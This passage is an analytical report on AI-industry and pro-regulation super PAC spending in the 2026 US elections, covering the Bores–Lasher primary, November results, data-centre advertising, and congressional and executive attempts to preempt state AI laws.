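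Lasher's victory has a simpler local explanation. He had worked for both Nadler and Hochul, and both supported him. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* dates Nadler's endorsement to 9 February. Lasher also had Bloomberg's money, and observers expected him to win. He campaigned on his long experience in Democratic politics and on issues such as housing. Bores had strong endorsements too, including one from the New York State AFL-CIO, the state's main union federation, according to The Nation (2026). Each man also had a local base. *The Race at the Center of Everything* places Lasher's Assembly district on the West Side and Bores's on the East Side. With Lasher's win, Nadler's seat stayed with a West Side politician.

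These local advantages are the most likely reason that Lasher won, but they don't explain how Bores got so close. The attack on Bores probably helped him by attracting money, whether or not voters' anger helped too. No one can rule out that the Palantir advertisements cost him the last few points.

The RAISE Act can't explain the result, because the two men who backed it received 74% of the vote between them. Lasher was tougher than Bores on data centres, since he supported a halt to new construction and Bores didn't. Schlossberg also criticised Bores, calling his proposed rules "a dream come true" for technology companies. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. Carson had said a week earlier that "we win either way", since Manhattan Democrats would get a congressman who favoured regulation whichever of the two front-runners they chose.

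### An audience of other politicians

The network's $8 million in spending on this race makes more sense as an attempt to influence other politicians than as an attempt to get a friendlier congressman for Manhattan. According to the deterrence theory of super PAC spending, a group can attack one politician to change the behaviour of hundreds. A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill has to weigh the credit she may gain against the chance of an attack and the damage it might do. One expensive, well-publicised defeat makes that risk look worse to every legislator who hears of it. Because the spending can deter so many legislators, it can cost little for each one even when the cost per vote in the district is enormous.

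Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, according to The Argument. Both candidates lost. Fairshake also gave money to safe incumbents and to both sides in close races, as *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* describes. According to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, it probably also persuaded many politicians it never attacked to go easy on the industry.

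Adam Billen, Encode AI's vice president for public policy, thought the first two advertisements against Bores were part of one plan. He thought the December one was meant to show politicians that regulating AI would get them into trouble, and the January one to show how much trouble. The theory also explains why the network chose a liberal district full of journalists, where other politicians were bound to notice. In Texas, the network showed politicians the benefit of supporting AI by spending more than $700,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican who promised to protect America's "AI dominance", though the advertisement itself never mentioned AI.

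Billen opposed the network, but legislators did feel threatened. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who keeps in touch with some 20 colleagues working on technology, called the situation "terrifying" and said they were all nervous. She said the pressure also made them more willing to help one another. Bores claimed that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI, which, if true, means the threat was working well before anyone voted.

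It seems to have weakened afterwards. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate on the same scale. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser about to join OpenAI, suggested in the same article that the network might have done better to support Bores, given Lasher's position on data centres. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia won election to the state Senate after months of openly criticising AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Kovacevich, who remarked that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed", thought the regulation side was overdoing its optimism.

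Successful deterrence is also hard to detect. A bill that a nervous legislator never introduces leaves no record, and the legislators who give interviews are likely to be the ones who weren't frightened off. Fiefia's victory shows that a politician could defy the industry and win, but not how many others decided against trying.

Leading the Future faced two obstacles that Fairshake had not. Bores pointed out that few people outside the industry think about cryptocurrency, whereas everybody was thinking about AI. Carson said that the crypto fight had lacked a "countervailing voice", meaning a group with money on the other side. One primary can't show which obstacle mattered more, but the answer affects how much leverage the public has. Politicians could follow their voters without anyone's protection if public feeling was enough to blunt the threat, but if rival money was necessary, they could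 do so only while another group of donors was willing to pay.

Carson said Public First's purpose was to remove the fear that a "Death Star" would destroy any candidate who raised AI policy. In effect, his network offers to back politicians against the industry. Such rivalry among elites can help the public, because a legislator who is less afraid of donors has more freedom to do what voters want. But Bores lost even with the network's support, and the next legislator to write a bill like his will have that support only if Public First's donors think the race is worth the money.

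## AI money in the November 2026 general election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and most of the candidates backed by each of the two AI networks won. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit. Two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported this, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) put the Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans by 1 December, so no Senate seat was still undecided. Leading the Future's final record is between 41 and 43 wins out of 48, depending on the two late results.

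Even at the lower figure, the industry network won 85% of its races, compared with 59% for Public First. This seems odd, because the industry network holds the less popular position.

### Safe seats and win rates

A network can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorted Fairshake's races by how close they were. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing causes.

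Leading the Future also backed favourites. In May it promised $2 million for Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, and Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described its candidates in Louisiana and Oklahoma as front-runners. Sledge used federal filings and independent race ratings to find that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put their general-election spending at $8.5 million.

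Based on those totals, 5% is about $3 million. The figures stop a few days before the election, so they may miss some late spending on South Carolina's Senate race, where groups tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million. Even if Sledge's count left out all of that money, adding it would raise the share to only about 12%.

A fairer test would compare a network's wins with the number its candidates could expect without its help. If 48 candidates each have an 88% chance of winning, about 42 should win, and roughly that many of Leading the Future's candidates did. House incumbents usually win more than 88% of their races.

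Public First took more risks, and its record also depended heavily on party. Its Republican candidates did worse than its Democratic ones, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. In close races, then, a candidate's party was a better guide to the result than which AI network had paid for the advertising. Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but if voters had been judging AI regulation, more of the Republicans Public First backed should have won.

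AI money probably had more effect on who reached the general election. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her North Carolina primary, helped by more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. Public First also supported two new members of Congress who had written major state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California. Both men's views on AI were well known before Public First spent anything on them, so its money can only have affected who holds the seats.

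### Why the totals disagree

The two networks' totals add up to at least $117 million. Stan reported that White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Such trackers mostly count what committees report spending for or against federal candidates. A network's own total may also include spending on governors' races, issue advertising by its nonprofit, and donations to other committees, such as the $3 million that Public First gave to a group supporting Wiener.

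Earlier counts also vary. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the tracker had found $55.5 million in federal spending by August, and that more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state-level races. Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) had already reached $54 million in June because it followed a longer list of committees.

| What was counted | Date | Spending | Reported by |
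|---|---|---|---|
| 17 AI-linked committees | 12 June | Over $54 million | Tech Oversight Project |
| AI super PACs, federal races | August | $55.5 million | Arizona Capitol Times |
| The two main networks, congressional races | Late October | $59.2 million | The Intercept |
| AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | November | $79 million | Stan |
| Public First, by its own count | November | Over $63 million | NDTV Profit |
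| Leading the Future | November | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |

Public First's own figure of $63 million is the hardest to reconcile with the others. TechCrunch found that Leading the Future had spent $27.4 million on primaries, which leaves about $23 million of the Intercept's primary total for Public First. Neither network spent heavily on candidates after the primaries. The $63 million must therefore include a good deal besides direct spending on congressional candidates, so it is not good evidence that the pro-regulation side outspent the industry.

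Fundraising totals are even less precise. An announced total, such as the $125 million that Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported for Leading the Future in February, can include pledges and money raised by affiliates. Adding up filings counts some money twice, because a gift from the main committee to one of its party arms appears in both sets of accounts.

The Campaign Legal Center, a campaign-finance watchdog, has filed complaints about Leading the Future's spending. According to Everhem's *The Shadow War for Congress*, a weak source for so serious a charge, Think Big paid $6.4 million, nearly 97% of its spending, to a newly formed company called Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission paid $4.1 million to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Super PACs must name the vendors and subcontractors they pay, and the complaints allege that the network used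 these two companies to hide theirs.

### Advertising about data centres

Candidates and parties spent far more attacking data centres than the AI networks spent on candidates. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, counted $173 million in general-election ads about data centres by the end of October, almost all of them negative. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that the firm, when asked, could not find a commercial that made an openly positive case for data centres.

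The sum is large for a single new issue but small for the election. Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026) reports that political advertisers spent more than $12 billion over the whole cycle, so data-centre ads made up about 1.4% of it. Estimates also depend on which ads are counted. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) reported $7.6 million in television advertising by early September, based on AdImpact data. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) used data from the same firm but reported more than $45 million by the end of August. It counted every ad in races for governor, House and Senate that mentioned data centres, so an ad about electricity bills that mentioned one once could count in full.

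By then, Republicans had spent about $22 million and Democrats about $21 million, according to NPR. More than half of the Republican money was spent in Georgia. The general-election count was $140 million for Democrats, $28 million for Republicans and $5 million for independents. The two counts cover different periods, but Democrats had become the main advertisers on the subject by the autumn.

Online political ads also turned against data centres. In January, 42% of the political ads on Facebook and Instagram that mentioned data centres supported them and 31% were critical. By October, 3% supported them and 57% were critical, according to Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026). Pew classified more than 20,000 ads with an AI model, which was 95% accurate when checked against human coders on a sample of 300.

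More than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centres by late September, according to an Absecon Group analysis described in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Almost none of the politicians who wanted more data centres tried to persuade voters to want them too. The ads show what campaigns thought would win votes, and public opinion may have moved much less than the ads suggest.

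### South Carolina, Ohio and Texas

Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than any other general-election candidate. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Reports of how much the network spent on Graham range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million, mostly because they count different committees. American Mission, the network's Republican arm, spent just over $2 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The higher figure also includes Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. It joined in the last weeks, as the seat began to look vulnerable (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

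Some of the network's worst failures look like ordinary safe-seat investments that a Democratic wave turned into losses. In September, Leading the Future announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in South Carolina, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Dakota, all states that Republicans normally win. In Montana, American Mission spent $590,428 on House candidate Aaron Flint. He also lost, although Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had called his district reliably Republican in April.

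Graham lost despite the industry's money, and Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Andrews had also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, and Democrats were gaining almost everywhere that night, so the nickname may have had little to do with her loss.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his campaign to return to the Senate. One of his ads called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and another called him the "chief reason" Ohio had so many. Brown spent 38% of his advertising money in July and August on ads that discussed data centres, according to Sensor Tower figures in Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms*. Over the general election, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data-centre ads in Ohio, and Republicans spent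 nothing. Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*.

Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, but the crypto industry spent even more against him in 2026, $64 million, and he won. Something other than crypto advertising must have mattered a great deal in at least one of those years. The fight over data centres was new in 2026, but Brown was also now running against the party of a sitting Republican president, and the Ohio result isn't enough to separate their effects.

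Texas has more planned data centres than any other state. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had called for an immediate moratorium on them. By late October Abbott was also asking for restrictions, so both candidates wanted to limit data centres, though Hinojosa wanted to go further. Democrats also won nearly every other statewide race, even though Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas. Republicans lost so many races that Abbott's record on data centres probably wasn't the only cause.

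If voters' anger caused Abbott to shift his position before the election, that shift may matter more for popular leverage than his defeat. But he still lost, and other politicians may conclude that changing position late does little to help them.

### What advertising can change

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments. In each, a campaign contacted a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compared how they voted, or said they would vote, with a group that wasn't contacted. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was about zero. Voters could already see each candidate's party, and most chose on that basis. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help people choose.

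In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties that lay in different television markets and so saw different amounts of advertising from each side. They found that candidates who aired more ads than their opponents gained votes, with much larger gains in races for Congress and state offices than in presidential races. Most of the gain came from persuading people rather than getting supporters to turn out.

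The findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected tested canvassing, phone calls or mail. Television ads do have an effect, but it is modest and can decide only fairly close races. On either finding, a few million dollars probably could not have saved Graham from a large national swing.

These studies are harder to apply to the $173 million. Sides and his colleagues measured a candidate's advantage in all advertising, whereas the Democrats' five-to-one advantage was on a single topic. In Ohio, Republicans and their allies had plenty of money for ads about other things. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion in some general elections where a candidate held an unusually unpopular position, but only when campaigns also worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters. Husted may have held such a position.

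Democrats ended the year with at least 259 House seats and 30 governorships, including six they had taken from Republicans, but their victory also has simpler explanations. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and voters in the exit poll rated several other issues above AI. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, but he warned against drawing "a direct causal line to candidate losses". He thought the issue was linked to household costs in general.

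A wave this large makes any group that opposed Republicans look effective. The Invest in Tomorrow Coalition is a super PAC backed by renewable energy companies and by Chris Larsen, who also paid for ads supporting Bores. It expected to win 12 or 13 of its 18 races. After the Indiana Republican Victoria Spartz lost, the group said it wanted her "to know it was us", according to Holzman in *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap*. The group spent $2 million on that race and may have helped, but it would have claimed credit even if the wave alone had defeated her.

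### The donors pull back

Leading the Future lost some of its best-known backers before the election. Brockman withdrew his second $25 million in September, after OpenAI employees protested. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesman that he wouldn't give again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

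Sledge's article linked the fall in spending after the primaries to public hostility. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign-finance watchdog, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That is plausible, but the timing has other explanations. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that it concentrated on primaries because its money did more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy, which is consistent with the research on advertising. The group had already been backing safe candidates well before the Bores result. Public First also largely withdrew from direct support in the general election, Miller and colleagues reported, even though its position was popular.

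The network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, so a lack of money did not keep it out of close races. Brockman's second gift would have increased that balance without necessarily paying for any more ads.

Public hostility is a better explanation for what the donors did. Brockman and Conway could have let the network spend less without breaking with it in public. Brockman's employees had given him a reason to step back. Conway's new project suggests that he was worried about Democratic politicians, who were about to gain power in Washington. In both cases voters' dislike of AI mattered indirectly, because it made the network awkward to tolerate for people the donors needed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave the network $25 million each, showed no sign of a similar change, and Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

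### Sixty votes in the Senate

Leading the Future could lose some elections and still see AI regulation blocked. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said afterwards. It normally takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on a bill, so 41 who stick together can stop it. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes even if all their own members supported a bill, and the president could still veto it. Sledge suggested that the network's spending on safe seats might be meant to buy "a few friends in Congress" who could help to block a bill.

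However, the network benefits only if the politicians it backs continue to support its position. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stayed closer to the network's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

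In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship. A committee supporting him spent another $2.5 million on an ad in which he promised to protect families from data centres that raise their electricity bills. Donalds eventually supported state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's donors oppose. At least one politician, then, took the industry's help and still sided with the majority, probably because he needed votes more than he needed further industry money. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending.

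Hunt's arithmetic also works against his own side, because the single national rulebook that Leading the Future wants would normally need the same 60 votes. Blocking a federal bill leaves state laws in force, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

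## The attempt to override state AI laws from Washington

Congress passed no law overriding state AI laws in 2025 or 2026, although Republican leaders, the Trump administration and much of the technology industry wanted one. Republicans tried to attach preemption to a budget bill, then to a defence bill. When both attempts failed, Trump issued an executive order against the state laws and sent Congress a framework for legislation. The most detailed bill came from a Republican and a Democrat in the House. After the November election, the Democrat rewrote the bill's preemption clause to let stronger state laws survive.

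Meanwhile, states were legislating quickly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### How the ten-year moratorium fell

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. He argued that state rules would hinder the market's growth. Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". This was a good way to keep the dispute small, because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, and few voters would look for AI policy among taxes and spending.

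*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes an outcry from state attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators, who called the measure "reckless". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that child-safety, consumer and states' rights groups had opposed it too. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it.

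Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the senator whose change of mind mattered most. Her state has a large music industry and passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of performers' voices. Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the provision, with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. About a day later she abandoned the deal, saying it would still let technology companies exploit both groups. She then joined Democrats in proposing to delete the whole provision, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025.

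Cruz himself voted to delete it, so the margin greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Once the compromise collapsed, its remaining supporters probably saw no reason to publicly back a measure that was going to fail.

State officials had reasons to object that had nothing to do with AI. Governors and attorneys general lose power whenever Washington takes over a subject, and they would probably have complained even if the public had been indifferent. But Congress has overridden state laws in many other fields despite such complaints, so they are unlikely to fully explain why this attempt failed. The failed compromise suggests that concern for children and artists also mattered. Cruz offered exceptions for both, presumably because senators found those objections the hardest to dismiss.

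Public opinion was broadly on the opponents' side. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. However, the centre conducted the survey months after the Senate vote, and respondents who wanted one strong national law could have given the same answer as those who wanted to protect state laws.

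AI ranked so low among voters' concerns that few senators can have feared losing an election over the moratorium. Public opinion more likely influenced them through the state officials, who could reach senators in their party and present a defence of their own powers as a defence of children. These officials were an elite faction whose interests happened to match what most people wanted. Without them, a majority that did not feel strongly about AI would have been unlikely to notice the provision in time.

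### From the defence bill to an executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were considering using the defence bill for a second attempt to override state AI laws. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members find it hard to vote against one over a single unrelated provision. Trump appealed to the public on social media, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning that China would otherwise catch up. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal a "poison pill".

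The second attempt also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes. The president's public support was not enough to pass it. Much the same coalition had opposed it, but party leaders never held a separate vote on it, so it is harder to tell whose objections were decisive.

Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. His authority to do this is disputed. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president cannot eliminate state laws or ban states from regulating AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy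 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

By Butler's account, the order's direct effect is limited, but a state may still change a law rather than risk a lawsuit and the loss of federal money. The threat resembles Leading the Future's attack on Bores, since both can discourage politicians who are not attacked themselves. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also raised objections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Some of Trump's own supporters opposed the order too.

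On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC proposed to treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Under this doctrine, courts sometimes set aside a state law that conflicts with federal law even though Congress never explicitly overrode it. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. By late November, no court seemed to have settled the question.

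### Colorado and Utah

Colorado had already weakened its AI law when the FTC voted. The state's 2024 AI Act, one of the broadest in the country, targeted discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

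The lawsuits may have ended a law that was already in trouble. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had postponed it in 2025, before Trump's order. Either way, public support for AI regulation didn't save it. Majority support for regulation in general does little to protect a complicated statute that few people have heard of, particularly when the governor has doubts about it.

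In Utah, the White House stopped a state AI bill with a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed a law for developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. The bill would have required the biggest companies to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Fiefia then withdrew the bill, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

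In the Republican primary on 23 June, Fiefia beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but his dispute with the White House did not hurt him much.

The White House had the advantage in February because it needed to persuade only a few legislative leaders, who had their own reasons to stay on good terms with a Republican president. Utah's voters had no say until June, too late to save the bill. Axios reported that Fiefia intended to keep working on AI in the Senate, where the leaders who let the bill die will have to deal with him as a colleague.

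Other states resisted. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it anyway, even though Trump's order was already in force.

### Offers to the opposition

In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House still wanted Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", but it now offered something to several of the groups that had helped defeat the moratorium. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) lists the framework's protections for children, safeguards against rising energy costs and scams, and measures to help people prevent unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness. States would keep their general consumer and child-protection laws, control over their own use of AI, and their zoning powers, which determine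 where data centres can go.

Blackburn, who had done much to defeat the moratorium, was already proposing a similar trade when the framework came out. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act combined preemption with protections for children, creators, conservatives and communities, which the conservative activist Mike Davis called the "4 Cs". She had evidently objected less to preemption itself than to what Cruz offered in return.

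These offers are evidence that the public had some influence. Republicans had learned that they could not pass preemption without giving something to parents and artists, who had far less money than the technology industry. But the White House also opposed a new federal AI regulator and wanted to rely on existing agencies and "industry-led standards". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

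### The search for a bipartisan bill

Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful cyber capabilities. If so, she joined the negotiations because of a new technical danger rather than pressure from voters.

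On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Independent auditors would check each company every six months, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used the models.

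Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, Illinois and New York (Bores's RAISE Act). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Opponents had started appealing to the public before the draft came out. That week Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by Public First's co-founder Brad Carson, began running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard for AI regulation into a maximum. The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen also criticised the preemption clause. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia,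 signed a letter against it. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

Trahan's opposition was harder to ignore than what Cruz had faced in 2025, because much of it came from her own party's allies. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Five days after the draft's release, Trahan told reporters she was open to changes, as Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported.

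On 23 July she and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers training models above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect state laws on children's safety or on businesses that merely use AI.

*Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, credits the change to criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. The group had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad, and it supported the new bill. A politician would rather say she listened to experts than that she gave in to advertising, so her office's account may understate the effect of ARI's campaign. But the revision matches what Public Knowledge had asked for, and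 a small group of specialists can win such a change without the public noticing.

ARI thought the new bill was better but still unacceptable. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that the three-year limit had disappeared, so the bill would bind the states permanently. Fiefia was still criticising the three-year clause in December, but it belonged to the June draft. The sponsors had narrowed the override and also made it last longer:

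| Version | State laws it would override | Duration | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models | Three years | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | New duties on frontier developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date | Overridden |
| Trahan's revision, 19 November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not yet released | Survive |

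### The case for one rulebook and the case for fifty

Supporters of preemption say that companies operating nationwide can't easily follow dozens of different laws. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most and that some services might leave states where compliance was too hard. Trahan put more emphasis on safety, saying in July that a single standard could protect the public from catastrophic risks without slowing innovation.

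CCIA's economist estimated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so more than nine-tenths of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws delay adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

Fiefia replied that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments federal lawmakers could learn from, and said that three years was "a lifetime in AI". Butler accepted that federal law could bring consistency, but he wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Carson objected that under the July bill states would lose their powers immediately, while the private auditing industry meant to replace state oversight would take years to develop. Until then, the largest developers could face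 less supervision than before.

The patchwork argument is stronger against broad laws like Colorado's original act than against rules for frontier developers. A small firm is unlikely to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, and the handful of companies that do can afford lawyers in several states. The FRONTIER Act would do little for the small businesses Schruers was worried about, because it would leave in place most of the rules that affect them.

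Fiefia's Utah bill is hard to reconcile with his view that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Much of the bill concerned the safety plans and incident reports of frontier developers, which are among the subjects that the FRONTIER Act would reserve for Washington. He could reasonably answer that states should fill the gap until Congress passes a law.

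### Trahan's change after the election

On 1 September Trahan was still urging the Republican-led House Committee on Energy and Commerce to take up the bill as introduced (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, she published a summary of a revised version with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. According to Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures when companies use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

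The timing suggests that the election changed Trahan's position, most likely because it changed whose help she needed. In a Republican House, a Democrat could not get a bill to a vote without Republican support, and Obernolte would give his only in exchange for preemption. From January, Democrats would control the committees and the floor. She could then put more weight on the wishes of fellow Democrats, unions and safety groups, who had always disliked preemption.

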